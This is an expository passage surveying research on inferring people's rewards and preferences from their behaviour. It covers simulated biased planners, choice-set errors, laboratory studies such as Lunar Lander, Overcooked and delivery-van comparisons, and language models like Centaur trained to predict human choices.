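When the observer had exactly the right model, biased people were often more informative than rational ones. Every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which 30 actions by a biased person revealed more about the reward than 30 by a rational person. On a slippery grid, for example, a rational person backs away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a single step reveals which one they prefer.

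Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. A driver wanted to merge between two slower cars, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. Guessing gives a log loss of 1.39. The observer scored 1.38 when drivers planned seven steps ahead, because these drivers merged in much the same way whatever their weight on speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their weight on speed was high enough. This reduced the observer's log loss to 0.69, which is equivalent to giving the true weight a probability of one half instead of one quarter. But the observer knew exactly how far ahead each driver planned, which an assistant to a real driver would not know.

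### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's biases instead of listing them in advance. They trained a neural network to model how the person plans, including any flaws, and used it to infer the rewards. Any reward can fit any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, so they had to add assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments.

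They combined this assumption with one of two others. In one version, the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks, uses those tasks to learn how the person plans, and then infers the rewards in the rest. In the other, the observer assumes the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to copy a perfect planner, and training then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

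A real person's reward is hard to know, even in only some tasks. The podcast host Daniel Filan, interviewing Shah about the paper, mentioned a trick from economics of paying people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares, using 8,000 demonstrations each time. They simulated six planners, each with and without random noise: an optimal one, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted one, one that overestimated the chance of a move succeeding, and one that underestimated it. They scored each method by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward function. They also measured how often each method correctly predicted the simulated planner's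 moves after the walls had moved.

The first three columns below give the average share of reward, and the last gives the accuracy of the predictions:

| Method | People without noise | People with noise | Everyone | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% | 67% | 59% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% | 59% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% | 60% |
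| Network, learns planner starting from optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% | 61% |
| Network, learns planner with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% | 69% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal choice | 96% | 48% | 72% | 24% |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than either standard assumption, mostly because it didn't require knowing whether the person was noisy. The version that started from an optimal planner did about as well as whichever standard assumption suited each group. Known rewards helped further with noisy people, though Shah told Filan he had expected a much bigger difference.

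Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network in place of an exact planner. This held for simulated people without noise, for whom the exact planner scored 96% even though most of them were biased, but not for noisy people, because the planner's assumption of optimal choice was badly wrong for them. The test was also forgiving, since success on these grids depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, as Shah explained to Filan.

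The last column shows that predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a method recovers rewards. Of the six methods, the network with neither extra assumption was the best at predicting people's moves but the worst at inferring their rewards, and its inferred rewards were almost worthless. The exact planner was the worst at predicting moves but the best at recovering the rewards of people without noise. High accuracy is difficult for any method on these grids because several moves are often equally good.

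A later approach falls between a fixed list of biases and an unrestricted network. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, represent a person's limits by how long a planning procedure runs before it stops, and infer that running time along with the person's goals.

### Options the person never considered

In the experiments so far, the observer had the right list of things the person could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when that list is wrong. In their example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

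If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied cases where the person's choice is on both lists. They simulated people crossing four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava, and drew the lists at random from routes that are best under some reward function. They tested 24 cases of each kind of error.

They measured regret against what the robot would have earned with the right list, so a negative figure means that the mistake happened to help:

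| Error in the robot's list | Is the best route open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacks | No | 0.23 |
| Omits some and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, one of which accounts for about half of the average.

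In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of the person's preferences. Suppose a person can take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. If the robot's list of possible routes contains that route and several shorter, safer ones, the person appears to have chosen the worst route on the list. The robot concludes that the person prefers lava and longer routes. This can't happen if the list includes every route the person could have taken, because at least one of those routes is worse than the chosen one.

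The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the robot's exactly reverses the regret if the person would choose the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. This result doesn't apply to the peanut example, since a shopper who had noticed the cheap pack might have bought it.

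Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of a long list. Their averages support this, but a long list, like the supermarket robot's, can still cause errors. In a separate test on a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, while the robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava by never going to the goal. This extra route alone produced a regret of 0.67.

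### People who are still learning

All these simulated people have fixed habits. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates people who learn about their environment as they act. In the simplest case, a person chooses between two buttons that each deliver an apple or a banana at random. Somebody who knows that the buttons are equivalent has no reason to prefer one, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. But somebody who doesn't know this tends to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other, so an observer can infer their preference from how their choices change.

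Giles and Chan also built an environment in which people with fixed habits would behave identically under four different rewards, much like the altered rewards in the two rooms. After watching such people for 500 rounds, the observer had learned nothing about which reward was the true one. It could eventually identify the true reward with near certainty by watching a learner with a β of 5, because it saw how each reward the learner received changed the next choice.

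To identify the true reward, the observer had to know that the person was learning. On a 5-by-5 grid, each of 25 candidate rewards began with a probability of 4%. After 181 rounds, an observer who wrongly assumed fixed habits gave the true reward barely more than 4%. Observers who expected learning but had the wrong learning rule usually did much better. For one type of learner, observers using a wide range of wrong rules still gave the true reward at least 20%. The earliest rounds were the most misleading for the observer who assumed fixed habits, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them.

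Abdel Sadek and colleagues returned to this question in 2026, using theorems rather than simulations. They proved that an observer may find the best action without learning how much better it is than the others. Their proof uses a person who takes the same action from the first day. That person has no regret if the action is best, and also none if all actions are equally good, so the same behaviour fits both cases.

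When the person becomes Boltzmann-rational, the error in the observer's estimate of the rewards comes from the limited number of observations and from the person's mistaken beliefs about what is rewarding. Both parts of the error shrink over time if the person learns fast enough. But the upper bound on the error grows as the person's rarest action becomes rarer, so the guarantee is weak for things people hardly ever try.

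### The limits of the researcher's list

In all of these simulations, a researcher thought of the person's flaw and could program it. Alice's second observer did well because hyperbolic discounting was among the possibilities it allowed. Shah and colleagues did not tell their network which bias to expect, but they tested it on biases from the existing literature. The word "bias" covers very different kinds of mathematical objects. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes many ways to build toy agents with preferences and biases, none of which seems universal.

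Filan raised a related objection in his interview with Shah, which was that many human errors come from a mistaken picture of the world, while the simulated planners mostly work from an accurate one. Shah replied that a planner can include a distorted model of the world, but acknowledged that this differs from a person misunderstanding a particular situation. Steinhardt and Evans describe somebody who keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords. It is hard to capture in a standard model that people remember some strings of characters and forget others, so an observer using such a model might conclude that this person likes resetting passwords.

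A method's failures in simulation are therefore better evidence of how it would work on real people than its successes are. If it misreads a simulated person with one simple flaw, we have little reason to trust it with a real person who has several. A success shows only that the method works for people whose flaws resemble the simulated ones. The researcher also gave the simulated person a definite reward function to find, and real people's wants may not take that form.

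## Laboratory studies with real people

When researchers test inference methods on real people, they usually assign the goal. An experimenter builds a game, tells people what earns points or money, and records how they play. The experimenter then applies the inference method to the record alone and compares the inferred reward with the payoffs in the instructions. The record contains real human mistakes, including kinds that no researcher would have thought to program into a simulated player.

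However, the experimenter assigns the goals in these studies. Someone who steers a toy spacecraft towards a landing pad wants to land there because they were asked to. Unlike a smoker's wish to quit, a goal like this lasts a few minutes and fits on a page of instructions. People may also have wishes of their own, such as getting the session over with, in which case the instructions describe only part of what they want. Researchers usually guard against this by discarding participants who did badly or seemed confused. This makes the test easier, because the remaining participants are the most likely to have adopted the assigned goal.

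### Twenty-five budgets

People's choices could be too contradictory for any objective to explain. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* with 1,182 people from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households. In each of 25 rounds, a participant split tokens between a blue account and a red one, and each account had an even chance of paying out. Every round, a computer drew a new random budget line, which set how many red tokens the participant had to give up for each extra blue one. On every line, at least one account could hold 50 tokens or more, and neither could hold more than 100.

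Suppose that in one round a person can choose 100 blue tokens, 50 red tokens or any mixture on the straight line between them, and takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits are 50 blue or 100 red, and the same person takes 40 blue and 20 red. That second choice would have used only 80% of the budget in the first round, so the person seems to prefer 20 blue and 40 red. The same reasoning applied to the second round suggests the opposite preference. No objective under which more tokens are better can explain both choices.

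*GARP for Kids*, named after an economic test of consistency called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, gives a similar example. It also describes an index that Afriat introduced in 1972 to measure how serious such contradictions are. Calculating the index involves shrinking every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. In the example above, they disappear when the budgets reach 80% of their original size, so this person scores 0.80. Somebody who never contradicts themselves scores 1.

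Choi and colleagues found that consistency varied widely within and between social groups. In their 2011 working paper, they report that less educated participants were less consistent than more educated ones, women less than men, and older people less than younger ones. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more household wealth on average, after the researchers controlled for income, education and family structure. Controlling for past income, attitude to risk and personality test results as well made little difference. This correlation suggests that the scores reflect something about how people decide outside the experiment, though it can't show that consistent choices make people richer.

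A high score means that some objective fits the person's choices, but that objective may not be the person's own. Somebody who puts every token in the blue account in every round scores a perfect 1. When a round allows at most 50 tokens in blue or 100 in red, this person takes an even chance of 50 tokens over an even chance of 100. An observer might conclude that the person likes blue, but the person may have misunderstood the rules or be clicking through the rounds as fast as possible.

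A low score may also mean either that the person has a definite objective but pursues it carelessly, or that they have no settled preference between some of the options. With only two accounts, the experiment can't distinguish people whose preferences are circular from people who have no preference between some pairs of options, because Rose showed in 1958 that with two goods every circular contradiction contains a contradictory pair. Choi and colleagues also let participants follow their own attitudes to risk, so there was no assigned reward function to check an inference against.

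### Players who misjudge the physics

Reddy and colleagues gave 12 participants a goal and studied one kind of mistake, a wrong idea of how the controls work. The participants played Lunar Lander, which Hong and colleagues later used, and steered the craft towards one of nine landing sites with a main engine and two side thrusters. They were recorded playing five games for each site. The reward included a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying off the screen, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site.

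Because the researchers knew the reward, they could infer what players believed about the game's physics. For each candidate version of the physics, they worked out how a player who believed in it would act, then looked for the version that made the players' real actions most likely. The candidates came from 100 random settings of seven quantities, such as engine power and game speed. Recording play at nine sites mattered because, with only one, an observer could explain anything a player did by assuming that the player expected every button to lead straight to the flags.

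The inferred physics that best explained the players' actions ran more slowly than the real game. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. In a slower game, where the forces are weaker, the same actions would have been closer to good play.

Researchers cannot directly observe a player's beliefs about gravity, so Reddy and colleagues tested the inferred beliefs by using them to help players. Whenever a player pressed a button, software used the inferred beliefs to predict where the player expected the craft to go, then took whichever action would bring it there in the real game. The software did not know the landing site. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also changed controls faster, taking 84 actions a minute instead of 18. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to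 5.25, even though the software was overriding their button presses.

Reddy and colleagues say that this improvement gives them confidence in the inferred beliefs. The improvement is fairly weak evidence, because the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. They compared the assistance only with no assistance, so we can't tell whether players improved because the inferred beliefs were accurate or because the craft was slower.

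Reddy and colleagues used only simulated players to test whether their method helps to recover a reward. These players moved around a seven-by-seven grid with muddled controls, so that the button for left might move them down. Standard IRL, which assumed that the players knew what the buttons did, failed to learn their rewards. It succeeded once the researchers had inferred the players' beliefs about the buttons from tasks with known rewards and included those beliefs in the model of the player. A method that learned the beliefs and the rewards at the same time did much worse, though still better than random play. With real players, the study showed better prediction and useful help but did not test recovery of the reward. Using the method elsewhere would first require some tasks in which the person's goal was already known.

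### Habits in a shared kitchen

The Boltzmann-rational formula treats a person's mistakes as independent of each other, but people tend to repeat theirs. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter with three routes to the office. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. A model that knows the commuter's goal and applies the formula to each trip will still predict route B on the fifth day.

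Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead. They assume that a person settles on one way of doing things and sticks to it, and that better ways are more likely to be chosen. Each observed action changes the probabilities of the policies the person might be following.

A simplified version of the commuter example shows how much this matters. Suppose route B is better, and half of all commuters choose afresh each morning, taking A with a probability of 0.2. The other half choose once, with the same probabilities, and keep to that route. After a commuter has taken A for four days, an observer who assumes fresh choices still gives A a probability of 0.2 for the fifth day, while one who allows for habits gives it 0.99.

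Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and cook and deliver soup together. They used recordings from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), for which Carroll, Shah and colleagues had recruited pairs of players online. The recordings they used covered three kitchen layouts, with 16, 16 and 12 games of about three minutes each. Carroll and colleagues had already removed games with very low scores, roughly those below what one person could have scored alone.

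In all three kitchens, the standard Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's next actions no better than chance. The policy-based model started each game with no data on human play, yet it did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games in the same kitchen.

These scores depend heavily on "stay" actions, which made up most of the recorded actions, so a model could score well by predicting that people would stand still. Laidlaw and Dragan also tried a model with no information about the reward. It rivalled the two best models until they left out the "stay" actions, after which it did poorly. Without those actions, the Boltzmann-rational model looked better than before but still did worse than both the imitator and the policy-based model.

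A good predictive model can make a machine a better partner. Laidlaw and Dragan trained software to cook alongside either the policy-based model or the Boltzmann-rational one, then paired it with a simulated person that imitated human players. The software trained with the policy-based model did better in every kitchen. In an earlier trial with 60 real people, Carroll and colleagues found that a partner trained alongside an imitator of human players worked clearly better with people in three of the five layouts than partners trained to play with other software, and about equally well in the other two. The imitator did not model why people act as they do, but everyone involved already knew that the goal was to deliver soup.

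The researchers did not infer the reward in either study. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when given the right reward can't infer that reward from behaviour, so their better model should recover rewards better. They left testing this to later work. The simulations by Shah and colleagues count against the first part of this argument, because the model that predicted behaviour worst was the best at recovering the rewards of simulated people who acted without noise.

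Allowing for habits also changes what an observer can learn about a reward. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether route A or B suits the commuter better, and assumes that a person takes the better route with a probability of 0.7. After four trips on A, an observer who treats each trip as a fresh choice is 99% sure that A is better for the commuter. An observer who allows for habits is only 82% sure, because four repetitions of a habit are little more informative than one. The second observer predicts the fifth trip better, but if the commuter really does prefer A, perhaps for the view, this observer will take longer to find out.

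### Which drive was better?

A researcher can show people two short pieces of behaviour and ask which they prefer, instead of watching them act. Developers use these comparisons to train reward models for AI systems. The standard assumption is that people prefer the piece that collects more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead prefer the piece with better decisions, as measured by regret.

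When actions have certain results, the regret of a piece of behaviour is

regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end))

where V is the most that somebody could still earn from a given position. Both models then turn scores into choices with the Boltzmann-rational formula, with β set to 1. In the standard model, the score is the reward collected. In the regret model, it is the regret with a minus sign.

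Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for every step it drives before reaching its destination. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and another shows it driving two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so the standard model predicts that people's preferences will split evenly. But the regret is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

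Knox and colleagues taught people to play a game of driving a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The instructions said that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller payoffs, also in dollars. They told people to do as well as possible for the van's finances. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues dropped anyone who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to missing it, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

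On comparisons not used for fitting, the regret model had a log loss of 0.57 and the standard model 0.62, while guessing would score 0.69. The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answers people gave, against 54% for the standard model. This is a clear improvement, though neither model predicts very well. Knox and colleagues had deliberately made the task hard, so that people could recognise bad driving but would often be unable to work out the best route.

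Knox and colleagues then used each model to infer a reward function, worked out the best way to drive under it, and scored that driving by the payoffs in the instructions. With 181 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly perfect driving, though the regret model's was almost always slightly better. With batches of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to nearly perfect driving more often. They had collected part of the data purely to improve the standard model's results. Without that data, the standard model led to driving that was worse than random.

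In this study, better prediction and better recovery of the reward did go together. The inference was easy in some respects, since the reward was a weighted sum of a few visible features and the participants had just learned the weights. Removing people who preferred to hit the sheep was reasonable, but it meant the researchers used the assigned reward to choose some of the data for testing whether they could recover that reward.

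Under the standard model, in which people compare clips by the reward collected, a learner can still predict every answer and recover the wrong objective. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns the van's loss of 1 into a gain of 1, so the best plan is then to keep driving and never deliver anything. But the change adds the same amount to any two clips of the same length, so people who compared them by reward would give the same answers. If people compare clips by regret, their answers change whenever the best plan does. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind are enough to determine which policies are best.

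*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a learner that assumes the standard model when people are comparing by regret. The learner ends up with numbers that measure how far each action falls short of the best one, and it treats them as rewards. These numbers are a version of the altered reward from the two rooms, with h equal to the most a person can earn from each state. They lead to good driving on the original map, but if somebody moves the destination, steps towards the old one still score higher.

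People may not always compare clips in the same way. A foolish gamble that pays off has high reward but also high regret, and someone might judge it by either. Nothing in the delivery game happened by chance, so the experiment can't show which people would use. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can use both, and that training or how the question is asked can influence which they use. If so, a developer could improve the inference by training people to compare clips as the model assumes, instead of changing the model. Their answers would then depend partly on the training, so a good fit would be weaker evidence of how people compare clips without it.

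### How far ahead people look

Standard IRL assumes that people consider all future consequences of an action. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allow for people who look only a few steps ahead, and further in some situations than in others. They tested the method on two simulated road tasks.

In the first study, 52 people crossed a series of roads within 30 seconds, over 5,803 rounds in total. They earned points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the colour of the car. In the second study, 47 people drove along a three-lane motorway and tried to overtake every other car. They earned more points for driving faster and lost points for crashing.

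Kim and colleagues started from adversarial IRL, in which one neural network learns a reward by learning to distinguish a person's actions from a planner's, while the planner learns to earn that reward. They replaced the single planner with four, which share the same reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. These were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in the crossing task, and covered between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds in the motorway task. A further network then learned how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

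The table shows how well three methods predicted people's next actions in rounds that Kim and colleagues had held out. As before, lower log loss means better predictions.

| Method | Crossing: actions predicted | Crossing: log loss | Motorway: actions predicted | Motorway: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no reward | 69% | 0.95 | 79% | 0.62 |
| IRL with varying foresight | 65% | 1.58 | 72% | 1.51 |
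| Standard adversarial IRL | 55% | 15.67 | 63% | 4.42 |

Allowing for limited foresight improved on standard IRL in both tasks, but imitation predicted best. The size of the improvement in log loss is mostly due to the standard method, which was often very confident and wrong. Each task had five possible actions, and giving all five the same probability would produce a log loss of 1.61, only slightly worse than the limited-foresight method. On the motorway, people left the controls alone about 79% of the time, so always predicting this would have been right about as often as imitation and more often than either kind of IRL. As with the "stay" actions in Overcooked, a method can predict accurately here without capturing much about the player.

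Kim and colleagues don't treat the learned reward as the true one, and their main check compares the rewards from the two IRL methods. These were similar, with an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the motorway. When they retrained the new method from a different starting point, its rewards correlated with those from the first run at about 0.80 and 0.87. The two methods' rewards therefore differed only slightly more than rewards from repeated runs of the new method. The new method's better predictions seem to have come mainly from a better planner rather than a different account of what people wanted.

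One result suggests that the learned rewards captured more than habit. Kim and colleagues sorted the crossing task into ten kinds of traffic situation. In all ten, the reward favoured stepping forward over waiting, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. One would expect this pattern from people who want to cross and are waiting for a gap. It also agrees with the instructions, which offered points for moving forward. However, the comparison is loose, and it doesn't test the learned reward by itself, because the planners also received some of the game's own payoffs at the end of each round.

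Kim and colleagues compared the inferred foresight with questionnaires to see whether it meant anything outside the game. More anxious people's foresight varied less between situations (correlation −0.30), but after adjusting for game scores, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and could easily have been due to chance. On the motorway, people who described themselves as impulsive changed their foresight more when another car was close, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. But the results for which drivers changed their foresight most were only weakly consistent across repeated training runs, so this measure does not yet reliably describe any one driver.

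### People as the observers

Researchers can also assess a model of a person by comparing its inferences with people's judgements of each other's goals. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked people to guess the goals of animated characters that sometimes made mistakes. In the first experiment, a character walked through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of which were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In the second, a character stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The researchers used answers from 18 people in the first experiment and 27 in the second. Participants earned more when they assigned a higher probability to the true goal.

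Alanqary and colleagues compared these guesses with a model that allows for three kinds of mistake. The character may plan only a few steps ahead, carry out a step it did not intend, or, in the spelling task, briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.88 in the maze and 0.89 in the spelling task. Both correlations were higher than those for a Boltzmann-rational model, which allows only for mistakes in single actions, and for versions of the model with one kind of mistake left out.

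In one maze, the character uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and gets stuck at the second. People realised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see it would never get there. The model that assumed short-sighted planning made the same inference. The Boltzmann-rational model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach without a key. In the spelling task, a character stacked blocks to spell "cwoer" before correcting it to "cower". People recognised the misspelling at once, while the Boltzmann-rational model rated "power" as likely as "cower" until the last block.

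In both examples, a more realistic model of mistakes identified the right goal where the Boltzmann-rational model did not. Alanqary and colleagues compared inferred goals, not predicted actions, so these results don't show that the fuller model would better predict a character's next move. The fuller model also wasn't better for every kind of mistake. When the only errors in the maze were a few false steps, models that allowed only for such errors matched people slightly better. In the spelling task, the Boltzmann-rational model worked well for short-sighted plans, probably because the character needed to undo only one or two actions.

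The correlations are also high partly because the researchers fitted each model to people's answers separately for every animation, reasoning that people also adjust to the individual they are watching. The correlations therefore show how well a model can describe the human judgements it was fitted to, and could be lower for a new animation. The researchers had also designed the blunders to match the kinds in their model. Both the people and the models started with a short list of possible goals, three gems or five words, that always included the right one.

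## Large models that predict human choices

Psychologists usually start with an idea about how people decide and test it on a few dozen choices. With enough data, they can instead train a flexible model to predict choices, then look for a theory in what it has learned. Some of these models now predict people's choices in experiments better than the theories researchers have compared them with. To build an assistant that acts on what people want, developers still have to infer an objective from those predictions.

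### Thousands of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues trained neural networks on choices between pairs of gambles. The dataset, choices13k, contains about 13,000 randomly generated pairs. According to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), 14,711 online workers made more than a million decisions about them. The workers received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus. In an example from *SimBench* (2025), machine A pays $26 with a probability of 95% and otherwise takes away $1, while machine B pays $21 with a probability of 95% and otherwise $23. A pays $3.55 more on average, but only B rules out a loss.

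Peterson and colleagues used 9,831 of the pairs to compare families of theories. Expected utility theory multiplies the probability of each outcome by how much the person values that sum of money, then adds up the results. Prospect theory also allows people to treat probabilities subjectively, for instance by giving small ones too much weight. Researchers normally choose the shapes of these curves themselves, but here a neural network learned whichever shapes fitted best. The table shows how often each kind of model correctly predicted which gamble more people would choose, on pairs it had not seen:

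| Model | What determines a gamble's value | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A learned curve for money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Learned curves for money and for probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, blended to suit the pair | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything about either gamble | 84.8% |

None of 21 other well-known theories outperformed prospect theory. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other gamble offered.

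The unconstrained network predicted best but offered little insight into how people choose, so Peterson and colleagues used it to find where the simpler theories failed. Its predictions differed most from theirs in two kinds of problem: pairs in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and pairs that set likely losses against high uncertainty. This led them to the mixture of theories. One of its money curves treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One of its probability curves is a straight line, and the other exaggerates small probabilities. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use. When one gamble's outcomes are all better than the other's, the model does not use the curves and predicts a fixed proportion of mistakes.

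The mixture is only partly readable, because networks still control the blending. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a search for short formulas on the same data. One formula predicted 82.4% of the majority choices, about the same as the learned version of prospect theory.

Even a readable curve may not determine a person's objective. Suppose somebody refuses an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. Perhaps a lost dollar matters twice as much to them as a dollar gained, which makes the gamble worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5. Or perhaps dollars lost and gained matter equally, but the person gives the chance of losing twice its proper weight, which makes the gamble worth 0.5 × 15 − 1 × 10 = −2.5. A theory that allows separate probability weights for losses can fit either explanation. An assistant acting for this person should refuse the gamble in the first case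 but probably accept it in the second, because the gamble earns $2.50 on average.

The data may also reflect much carelessness. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that networks trained on choices13k did worse on choices from laboratory experiments, and networks trained on laboratory choices did worse on choices13k. One network, trained first on choices simulated by a psychological model and then on a small set of laboratory choices, had a mean squared error of 0.005 on new laboratory problems and 0.028 on the online ones. The online workers' choices were closer to an even split, even when one gamble was plainly better. When Thomas and colleagues assumed that some workers guessed and the rest chose like the laboratory participants, with extra noise, the network's error on the online problems fell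 to 0.015. A model built to predict the same workers' choices should therefore include the guessing, but an assistant inferring their attitude to risk would have to remove it.

### One model for 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur to cover many kinds of experiment, including how people learn and remember, which a network trained on gambles can't predict. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers had rewritten the experiments as text, with each transcript covering one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. Training adjusted a set of added parameters,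 equal to 0.15% of the original number, so that the model assigned higher probability to people's actual responses.

Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tried Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table gives the log loss, where lower is better:

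| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the option people chose, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. It predicted better than these models in all but one experiment. The "new story" replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the task otherwise the same.

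These tests differ in how new they are. Psych-101 had no experiments with exactly three options of this kind, but it did have some with two and some with more than three. The comparison also favours Centaur because the psychologists' models each used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could read a person's earlier choices and adjust to that person. Some of its advantage may come from this adjustment rather than from a better account of how people in general decide.

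In a harder test, Centaur generated whole sessions, with its own previous choices as input. In one task, some people repeat choices that have just earned a reward, while others work out which first step is likely to lead to the best second step. Centaur's simulated sessions included both kinds of behaviour and mixtures of the two, as the human sessions did. Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the study, called the model "pretty impressive" in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, a New York Times article.

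### Critics of Centaur

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, explain how a model can fail in this way despite a good average score. Psychologists design an experiment around a few revealing comparisons, and a model may get these wrong while predicting most of the other responses well.

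Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur could fit almost any behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. A model like Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it. Its success therefore rules out very little about how the mind works, and if it had failed, researchers would not have known which idea about the mind to give up. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related point that Centaur reproduces the spread of human strategies in the two-step task but has no explicit mechanism for the forward planning that some of those strategies involve.

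Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a first step and say that it still has to be turned into a theory. Researchers disagree more sharply over whether Centaur uses the information that the participants used. Xie and Zhu argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that it might rely on patterns in people's previous choices, and tested it on transcripts that contained little else. Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. Both groups found that Centaur could keep most of its accuracy without information that a person would need to do the task.

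Each group tested only four experiments. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* adds that Centaur still did best with the full context, and that Liu and Ding did not address its success in new situations. The small loss of accuracy without the instructions is also weaker evidence against Centaur than it sounds, because somebody who read 50 rounds of a card game could often work out the rules.

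### Smaller models and missing information

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) repeated the removal tests on many more experiments and asked how large such a model needs to be. They trained fourteen language models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101.

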